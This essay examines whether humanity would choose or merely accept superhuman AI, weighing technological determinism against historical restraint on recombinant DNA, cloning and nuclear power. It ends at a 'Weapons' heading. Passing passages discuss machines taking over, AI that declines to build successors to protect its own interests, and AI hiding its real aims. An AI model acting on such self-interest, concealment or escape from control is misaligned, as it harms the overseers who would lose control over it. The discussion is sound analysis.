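# Would Humanity Choose the Transition to Superhuman AI, or Only Accept It?

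## What is being asked, and where the question comes from

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all intellectual tasks. No such system exists as of the end of 2026, though several companies are trying to build one. The transition is the change from today's AI to a world where superhuman AI is widely used. The question is whether people would choose that transition or only find themselves living through it.

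Choosing can mean several things. One is human purpose, in which people set what AI systems are for and can change it. A family that sets its thermostat to 19 degrees has given the heating a purpose in this sense, and can give it another tomorrow. Another is cost-benefit judgement, in which people compare the transition's benefits with its risks, and could decline or delay it. A patient offered surgery for a bad knee does this by weighing less pain against the chance of an infection, and may say no or wait a year. A third is moral choice, in which people judge whether the transition is right and are answerable for what they do about it. A driver who scrapes a parked car at night, with nobody watching, faces a moral choice about whether to leave a note, even though driving off would save the driver money.

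It is easy to have one of these without another. A haulage firm's routing software might send lorries past a primary school because that is the shortest way to the motorway. This serves the firm's purpose, but nobody has weighed the minutes saved against the danger to the children. A city council may carefully weigh the costs and benefits of a ring road and still wrong the families whose houses it demolishes without asking them. An engineer can judge a project wrong and resign over it without changing what the company builds. Similarly, a company could one day own a superhuman system that does exactly what the company wants, without most of humanity having decided anything.

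Passive acceptance means that the transition goes ahead without anyone having decided, on its merits, that it should. This could happen even if thousands of engineers, investors and officials each decided carefully about a product, an investment or a subsidy, because none of them would have decided on the transition itself.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea that superhuman AI would be a historical event, and not just another product, owes most to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence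 explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote this line usually leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

They also tend to leave out that *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat attributes this claim to the Cold War. Good thought humanity had too many dangerous problems to solve with its own intelligence, so he wanted something that could think better. He judged that the benefits of building the machine outweighed the risks.

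Good later suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening sentence. He said so in biographical notes for an award in 1998, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant. Extinction is one form of existential risk, which also covers any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Good had first argued for building the machine, but the notes compare humanity to lemmings and give international competition as the reason people could not prevent the machines from taking over. Competitive pressure is the loss that a firm or state expects if it holds back while its rivals do not.

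The 1965 argument gives no timetable. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds a separate argument about speed, which goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out unlimited doublings, but Chalmers argues that the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit, so the process could go a very long way before it stopped.

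Both arguments assume that each improvement will keep leading to further improvement. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that no one has given good reason to expect this. In most fields, researchers find the easy ideas first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Chip makers kept up their regular doublings between 1971 and 2014 only by adding money and staff, while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Fast growth also tends to level off. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth has slowed since then.

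This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion that makes machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It is a weaker objection to superhuman AI as such, because a system could greatly exceed the best human experts without an explosion. Thorstad is also willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may come near human intelligence.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

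Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made Good's explosion into a thesis about human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge would be surprised, the essay adds, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It lists four routes:

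- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The list mixes automation and augmentation, which economists distinguish. Automation is the use of AI to do a task in place of a person, and augmentation is its use to help a person do the task. Vinge had hopes for augmentation, which he called intelligence amplification.

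A singularity, in Vinge's sense, is a period when greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann using the word earlier, in a conversation about accelerating technology, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential. He argues by analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems at roughly the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what-ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would stand to people as people stand to animals, and so would not be humanity's tools.

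In Vinge's essay, the end of the human era means that people would no longer determine what happens. Humanity might also go extinct, though Vinge was unsure that this was the worst possibility.

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, mainly because of competition. He slightly qualified this by calling people "the initiators". Small things set off even the largest avalanche, he reasoned, so people are free to arrange the starting conditions, even if they cannot tell which small change would help. On this view, humanity can influence how the transition begins but not whether it does.

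### The exchange of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes his attempt to have the idea properly examined. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. In September 1998, anyone could join a two-week debate on a mailing list.

One of the thirteen, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, passed on a complaint by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher whom Hanson had also invited. Sandberg distinguished three ideas of a singularity. In the first, progress reaches its steepest point and then slows. In the second, the world becomes too strange to predict beyond a certain date. In the third, the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it overwhelms people. They end the discussion by saying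 that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. In his view, the event then comes to look like destiny, which promotes "a feeling of helplessness" in those who see it as inevitable. Broderick concluded that people who put off thinking about the subject because it seems too frightening or too silly lose their chance to influence what happens.

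This early statement of the worry about passive acceptance is more about people's beliefs than about the technology. If enough people think that nobody can refuse the transition, nobody will organise a refusal, which helps make the belief true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who much later campaigned for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, expressed this belief in the same exchange. He wrote in 1998 that the singularity happens to every civilisation that does not destroy itself first, and that no deliberate action would exempt humanity. In the same contribution, he gave 2005 as a target date for bringing it about.

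Unpredictability causes a different problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in the exchange that anyone who really believed that what lies beyond the singularity is unknowable would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to. They also couldn't weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. The belief threatens moral choice too, and Vinge came close to accepting this in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a lightly revised version of the essay, which says the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". Hanson asked Vinge to disavow the claim that things beyond the singularity are completely unknowable. Bostrom and Hanson have the stronger argument, because people can compare odds without knowing an outcome in detail, as a patient does when considering a knee replacement.

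Max More, a philosopher and advocate of human enhancement, doubted that the change would be sudden. He accepted that human-level AI would come, but saw no reason why it should lead at once to something far beyond human level, since plenty of human-level minds were already working on intelligence and had not managed it. He also argued that a superintelligence would not change the world overnight, because it would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and secure money and the cooperation of slow-moving people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". According to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hanson, who shared More's doubt about timing, noted that Vinge had answered More only by pointing to a reply to Bostrom.

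If More was right, people would have years to notice what was happening and object, but they might not use that time. A slow transition allows for what later writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made them needed. This could happen without any one day seeming like the time to decide.

Vinge's reply, which Hanson posted as *Singularity* (1998), reduced the thesis to two claims. The first is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for some more years. The second is that the progress that follows would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Neither is a claim that superhuman intelligence is unavoidable. The first depends on continued progress, which is partly up to people.

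### Possible, built, unstoppable

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence: that superhuman AI is possible, that someone will build it, and that nobody could stop it.

Chalmers argues that the transition is possible, but this argument doesn't address what people will actually do. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave intelligently. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle reply that an emulation might lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life.

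The claim about building is a prediction. Chalmers predicts that there will be AI at human level, then soon AI beyond any human, then soon AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, with each step holding only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, including people, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war that destroys the necessary industry. Others involve motives, since people might decide that a singularity would be bad and prevent the research that leads to it. Chalmers holds that considerations internal to AI cannot rule out defeaters, though other arguments might bear on how likely they are.

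Showing that nobody could stop it therefore requires showing that deliberate defeaters will always fail, which is a claim about governments, firms and publics. Technological determinism, the view that human choices do little to alter the course of technological development, would supply the missing step. Examples of restraint, meaning a deliberate decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could build, count against determinism. Vinge went directly from the first claim to the third when he wrote that if the singularity can happen it will, even with every government in deadly fear of it.

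### AI at the end of 2026

These distinctions have become pressing because the forecast dates for superhuman AI are now so close. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the singularity was already under way. By Vinge's standard that is premature, since superhuman intelligence has yet to arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates on 10 November after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive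 model had given that pace less than a 4% chance. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They wrote quickly and allow for errors in the modelling, and one of their simpler extrapolations points to mid-2028 for the AI researcher. A burst of acceleration also leaves open Thorstad's question of whether such growth lasts. But the 2027 forecast explicitly assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it cannot show that nobody could slow development down. Lifland and colleagues themselves call it incredibly urgent to pause or pace the most advanced development, ideally through an industry-wide halt followed by an international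 agreement.

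## Whether the course of technology is already fixed

Humanity has little reason to decide whether to build superhuman AI if someone will build it anyway. Vinge concluded that someone would, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He thought these advantages so compelling that a law or custom against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A country that outlawed the research would fall behind its rivals and still have to live with the machines.

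Vinge left some of the steps unstated. In full, the argument is:

1. Superhuman AI is possible, and further research will bring it within reach.
2. Once a technology is within reach, many people are able to develop it, so no one person, company or country can prevent it by abstaining.
3. Superhuman AI would give whoever had it a quick and overwhelming advantage over rivals.
4. People cannot jointly refuse a technology like that, or at least cannot keep up the refusal.
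5. Therefore someone will build superhuman AI, whatever people now decide.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. There is a good case that superhuman AI is possible, and Thorstad's objections to explosive growth do not refute it. The remaining premises are mostly about people, and the evidence for them comes from history.

Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety. Engineers could try to build rules into a superhuman machine to keep it obedient, but he expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them. Competition would then favour the dangerous version. This is hard to reconcile with his concession that people can set the initial conditions, because a cautious start would not last if rivals always moved to the most capable design. It might last if the better route were also the faster one, as Vinge hoped. He thought linking people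 closely to computers was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, and he suggested modest first steps, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

### Inventions that arrive on time

The fullest recent defence of inevitability comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend an almost unqualified technological determinism, in which people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever they choose. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in the way by banning some technologies and pursuing others, but this only delays the water's arrival at the valley floor.

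Much of the evidence concerns inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running an electric current through it. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this pattern so common that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed special explanation. Barnett and colleagues think that advances in AI also come soon after they become possible. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they infer that enough computing power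 to train a language model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Allan Dafoe, a social scientist at the AI company Google DeepMind, gave a reason for this promptness in a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors, long before the method had much impact, but they had to wait for computing to become cheap. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can try the experiment, so a breakthrough is unlikely to come much later than it could have. Dafoe concludes that for many breakthroughs in AI, there is a period in which someone will almost certainly make them.

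All this is good evidence that one person's refusal to develop a technology changes little. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But it is poor evidence that people cannot refuse a technology together. Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. If everyone able to develop a technology had agreed not to, it would not appear in a list of simultaneous inventions.

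The window for a breakthrough also depends partly on earlier decisions, since computing gets cheaper when people invest in better chips. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago lists several such decisions in the history of AI. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have made more money. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. His estimate is a guess that nobody can test, and Dafoe's point about cheap computing suggests a smaller number. But even a few years could matter a great deal if people needed them to prepare.

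Drago also doubts that developers are so easy to replace. He argues that few people can improve the most advanced AI, which is why Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher declined, reportedly had to add five hundred million to hire them. If Drago is right, a refusal by a few hundred people could slow the work more than a refusal by a few hundred aluminium chemists would have. But a refusal would have less effect as AI does more of the research itself, and by late 2026 AI was already speeding up work at one leading company.

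### The wheel and the stream

The other evidence for a fixed sequence comes from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the ancestors of the Aztecs and the Europeans had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated farmland, street grids around central plazas, currency, the concept of zero, professional soldiers and a hereditary nobility headed by a king. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but have much the same parts. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

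They include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently, and Drago uses the same example against them. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wagons. A lack of roads doesn't explain this, since the Maya paved causeways with lime cement, and one ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Some historians say the reason was a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry goods on their backs. He concludes that either societies have some choice about which technologies to develop, or the best technology for a job does not always get invented.

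Either conclusion is a problem for the claim that everyone follows roughly the same path. The Aztec case raises another problem, because two societies may be heading for the same inventions and still be many centuries apart. The Spaniards had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. That difference in timing was what mattered in 1519, and within two years the Spaniards and their local allies had destroyed the Aztec state.

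The conquest does suggest a more modest determinism, in which societies must adopt whatever their enemies will use to defeat them but can do without other technologies, such as wheelbarrows, indefinitely. Barnett and colleagues move towards this position when they discuss technologies that people have held back. They accept that the United States nearly ended its nuclear power industry, but say this was easy because coal, gas and rivers can also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning, which the world has so far refused, would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though they allow that people may delay it or regulate its use.

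Drago objects that nobody could prove this wrong. If a society forgoes a technology, a determinist can say that its advantages weren't decisive, and if the society adopts it three centuries later, the determinist can say that this was always going to happen. Someone could defend the claim that good restaurants never close in the same way, by taking every closure as proof that the food was bad.

This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues treat history, but it applies less to their prediction about AI, because they say in advance that AI has the decisive kind of advantage. They argue that machines can in principle do any task, so a country that declined to use advanced AI would quickly fall far behind. If the major powers refused superhuman AI for a century, the prediction would have failed, and they could not explain the failure away by saying afterwards that AI had never been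 very useful.

The claim of overwhelming advantage has a different weakness, which is that a technology gives its owner an advantage only if the owner can control it. Vinge thought that superhuman machines would not be humanity's tools, and if he was right, the country that built them first would gain very little. A government that understood this would have no competitive reason to hurry, and would have good reason to stop both its rivals and itself. Vinge can reply that governments may not understand this, or may each bet that their own machine will obey. That reply is plausible, but it relies on governments believing in an advantage rather than on a real one, and they can change their beliefs.

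Drago also argues that people can make a technology refusable by creating substitutes for it. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Then governments and investors paid for wind and solar power before either could compete. As production grew, costs fell, and renewable energy became competitive. The United States similarly paid for the technology to reach the Moon, which no ordinary market would have produced for decades. Both are examples of differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others.

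Dafoe has doubts about how far people can steer technology. He told 80,000 Hours that people probably overstate how different technology would look if someone had invested early in another path, because some paths are much more viable than others. To steer successfully, a person has to find two workable paths, one of which others are neglecting, and then foresee where both lead. Anyone who could reliably find such paths could make a fortune in business. Solar power was an easier case than most, since people knew what it would be for and what harm it would avoid, and it had decades to mature. Drago himself says that the long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change gave people time to respond, and that AI may not allow such a gap. The energy case is therefore evidence that people can change the order in which technologies become practical, but not that they can give one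 up, since the world still burns coal.

The Mechanize essay ends by advertising for software engineers. Drago thinks that people who truly believed their cause inevitable would not need to recruit or do anything else to bring it about. He compares the company to Karl Marx, who held that revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to help start one. There is no contradiction in trying to hurry something inevitable, but doing so assumes that people can affect when it happens. Barnett and colleagues share this assumption, since they want to accelerate automation to bring medical cures sooner. On their own account, then, the date is open to choice.

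### How competition selects technologies

Scholars of technology had debated a version of this question for decades. In the 1960s and after, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force with its own direction, which left people to make only the choices it required. Later sociologists studied how particular inventions came about and found competing ideas and many dead ends, but no such force. They found that the bicycle, for example, might have looked quite different.

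Dafoe began working on this as a student and published an account in 2015 that tries to be fair to both sides. He noticed that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find human choice everywhere, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared them to people studying water. Some see that wind makes ripples, others that stones make splashes, and someone else that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. The observation about the Moon is right, and the others would be wrong to dismiss it just because nobody has yet explained how the Moon could move water.

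Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. He agrees with the old saying that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it, but adds that competition can force people through. Most groups can ignore a new technology at first. If one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds of this, the technologies in use are the ones that helped their users compete. Over the long run, technology therefore appears to have followed its own course, although people made every decision.

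Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in the early seventeenth century, the government brought the gunsmiths together and paid them to stop making guns. By his account, the country eventually lost the skill. Japan kept largely to itself for about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return in a year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan did choose to give up guns, but it could keep to that choice only until a stronger power intervened.

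Competition can have this effect without war. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to avoid learning from crashes, and governments similarly try to work out which weapons they would need before anyone attacks. A minister who cites national security when funding AI research is responding to competition even if there is no apparent enemy.

This mechanism works only if the technology helps its users compete and rivals can reach those who refuse it. Being an island gave Japan time that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had. Competition also has to be intense, and Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened in the modern era, while the world has come to share more of a common culture. How much freedom people have over technology therefore varies by period and by technology.

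Dafoe's account gives the best reason to believe that refusals fail, and it shows what a successful one would need. Japan's policy collapsed because it didn't include the Americans. If every state able to build superhuman AI had joined in refusing it, there would be no outsider to end the refusal as Perry ended Japan's. Dafoe says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could use AI only where and as far as it was safe. Those who argue that superhuman AI is inevitable have to show that such coordination will never happen or never last, and examples of countries that abstained alone cannot show this.

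Some critics of the Mechanize essay add that coordination can improve. Humanity may not act as a single agent today, but it has become somewhat better at acting on shared intentions, and a civilisation that got much better at this could choose among the technologies available to it. AI might help. Dafoe mentions an experiment at Google DeepMind with a language model called the Habermas Machine, which read people's views on a policy question and wrote a statement of what they could agree on. The participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Citizens discussing a policy have much less to fear from one another than rival armies do, so this is only a small piece of evidence that the present level of cooperation isn't permanent.

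### Able to build it but unwilling

Competition might also fail to deliver superhuman AI for the simpler reason that people might not want it. Chalmers thought in 2010 that motives of this kind were the most likely thing to prevent it, though it was far from obvious to him that anything would.

He described two ways this could happen. Most people might stop wanting to create superhuman AI as it came closer, or some people might use legal, financial or military means to prevent the rest from creating it. He doubted that such prevention could succeed indefinitely.

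Either could happen at any of three points: before AI reaches human level, before it exceeds that level, or before it far exceeds it. At the later points, the motives of the AI systems also matter. A system somewhat more intelligent than people might decline to build a successor, because its designers made it unwilling or because it judged that a successor would threaten its interests. Chalmers accepted that a single system with a strong wish to build successors would be enough to continue the process if it came first. Otherwise, other systems might keep it in check. People who failed to stop AI at human level could therefore still have a chance to stop it later.

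He once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy, about preventing an intelligence explosion. They agreed that the American government would not try, because this would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This is almost exactly Vinge's argument, and it came from people in the profession that might have to carry out such a policy. But they were describing what the government would want, given what it expected from others, and did not say that it would be unable to stop. If governments hold back from a ban mainly because each expects the others to carry on, credible evidence that the others had stopped would remove much of the reason for holding back.

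### A disagreement about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the disagreement about inevitability is about how history works, although the people who disagree often assume it is about computers. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists are certain of the transformation, while weak ones think it likely. Nick Bostrom took the weak position in 2009, when he said that radical change depended on technical progress continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that nobody could guarantee either. Weak skeptics offer rival forecasts, while strong skeptics think long-range forecasts of technology are hardly worth making.

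Everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions, even if only implicitly. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it? How far back and ahead can anyone sensibly look when predicting technology? Will innovation keep accelerating, stay steady, or slow down as each new problem gets harder to solve? Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove an answer to any of these.

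The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological progress will keep accelerating, though they look at much the same history. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that new technologies take over from old ones in a series of ever steeper curves, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks the whole series is itself one S-shaped curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken its steep middle for endless acceleration. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72% of people; in the United States it has since reached about 92%. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams had made the opposite mistake. He extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity"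 by 2025 at the latest.

The news since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 has favoured the transformationalists. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in innovation, but it covers only months, and Kurzweil and Modis are arguing about change over centuries.

Their three questions also leave out whether people have to keep developing AI, as distinct from whether it will keep improving if they do. A person could answer all three as Kurzweil does and still think that governments could halt the work. Fisher and Severini come closest to addressing whether development has to continue when they discuss the effects of believing in inevitability. Those who think that superhuman AI is certain to come have a strong motive to get it first, and Fisher and Severini conclude that if it does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful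 competitors believed it was.

Sandberg worried in 1998 that belief in inevitability would make the public feel helpless. Fisher and Severini describe how the same belief can make companies and governments race. The two effects would reinforce each other, since a public that feels helpless is less likely to try to stop a race. But the belief is only part of the cause, because a company that thought superhuman AI avoidable might still want it for the profits.

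### Some day, or soon and in this form

The argument for inevitability gets much of its force from leaving out the date. The prediction that someone will eventually build superhuman AI is fairly safe, because it would be false only if every generation from now on refused, including generations with much cheaper computers and governments that nobody can yet imagine. The evidence doesn't rule out such lasting refusal, but it is a lot to expect. Chalmers is also thinking on a long timescale when he predicts human-level AI "before long", by which he means roughly within centuries.

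People alive today have more at stake in a narrower prediction, that particular companies will build superhuman AI within a few years, using roughly their current methods. None of the arguments from history supports that prediction. Barnett and colleagues grant that people can delay a technology, and Japan's experience suggests that a delay can last for generations when rivals stay away. A twenty-year pause might be enough for someone who wanted time to learn how to control superhuman AI, though it would be a failure for anyone who wanted it never to exist.

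*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that how a change happens matters even if the change is inevitable. The author thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire because governing distant colonies cost too much. But the colonies left in very different ways. The Americans broke away quickly, Canada and Australia took over power slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone in 1940 who was certain that India would become independent would still have had good reason to care how it happened. The author applies this to AI, arguing that a faster transition gives society less time to adapt and prepare, and that those who speed it up should defend that choice on its merits.

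People can also influence the form the technology takes, though perhaps less than reformers hope. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people could have invented the seat belt before the car and avoided decades of driving without one. He sees AI safety research as an attempt to do the same for advanced AI, but warns that the market would have produced some of this work anyway. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Since companies needed obedient models to sell, Dafoe thinks the method might have arrived only a couple of years later without those researchers. He therefore recommends working on problems that companies have little reason to solve in time, such as AI systems hiding their real aims.

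Who builds the first superhuman AI could matter far more than who patented the telephone, since the builders might decide whom it obeys. It made little difference to telephone users whether Bell or Gray got the patent, because either would have sold them much the same telephone. Dafoe explains the long trends of history by competition, but he also thinks that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals at moments like this one. For that reason, he left the research centre he had founded and went to advise the leaders of DeepMind. If he is right, a handful of people would make some real choices even in a transition that nobody could have prevented, while nearly everyone else would still passively accept it.

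## Technologies that people delayed or refused

Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail against any technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages. The best test of this claim is what happened when people tried to hold a technology back. People can refuse a technology, deciding not to build or use it at all, or delay it, perhaps until it is safer. In a managed release, developers build the technology but limit who can use it or what for, so a managed release of superhuman AI would still bring it into the world.

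### Biologists and their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the danger, and to keep deferring a few experiments. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the laboratories it funded.

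The pause had lasted about seven months. The technique went on to create the biotechnology industry, so the scientists had delayed a large advantage, but they gave up very little of it. The Institutes relaxed the rules over the next few years as the danger came to seem smaller than people had feared, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria. The delay ended because those who had asked for it were satisfied. It was easy to organise because few laboratories could do the work and many of their scientists knew each other.

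Human cloning is closer to a refusal. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the United States never passed a federal ban, yet nearly thirty years later no human clone has been confirmed. The refusal has lasted partly because few people want a clone and the procedure would be dangerous for the child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic modification of people, although either could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement with each other to abstain.

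One person did break the taboo on modifying people. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. No rush of imitators followed. A taboo can evidently survive being broken once if the harm is limited and others still disapprove.

### Nuclear power

The consequences of refusing nuclear power are unusually well documented, because some countries adopted it and others didn't. Jeffrey Heninger studied the case for AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes three ways in which countries turned against nuclear power.

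Italy gave up nuclear power by popular vote. After the Chernobyl disaster, 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to return to nuclear power, 94% of voters rejected the plan. Germany's government decided to close its plants after huge protests over the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last ones closed in 2023. Closing the first half of the plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement power caused about 1,100 early deaths a year. The benefit, in avoided waste and accident risk, was about $0.2 billion a year.

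In the United States, regulators made nuclear plants too expensive to build by repeatedly adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and between 1978 and 2013 nobody started a new reactor that was later finished. Heninger estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of the country's electricity would save $16 billion a year and up to 20,000 lives, assuming looser rules would have made American plants much cheaper. He could not tell whether opponents had planned the halt in construction or whether the regulator simply had no reason to care if anyone built plants. If nobody planned it, Americans gave up most new nuclear power much as people might passively accept superhuman AI.

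Competition from better technology only partly explains nuclear power's decline. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power never got much cheaper, while solar power and batteries improved enormously. This helps explain why nuclear power has not made a full comeback, but American construction stalled decades before solar power was cheap. Nuclear power also failed to get cheaper partly because regulators and protesters prevented construction. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023), also of AI Impacts, notes that engineers normally learn to build something more cheaply by building more of it. Nuclear costs were falling in this way until about 1970.

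Competition over AI may now be weakening this restraint. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says the current nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI companies' demand for power. It also says supporters of the revival use the race with China to justify dropping old safety thresholds.

### Weapons

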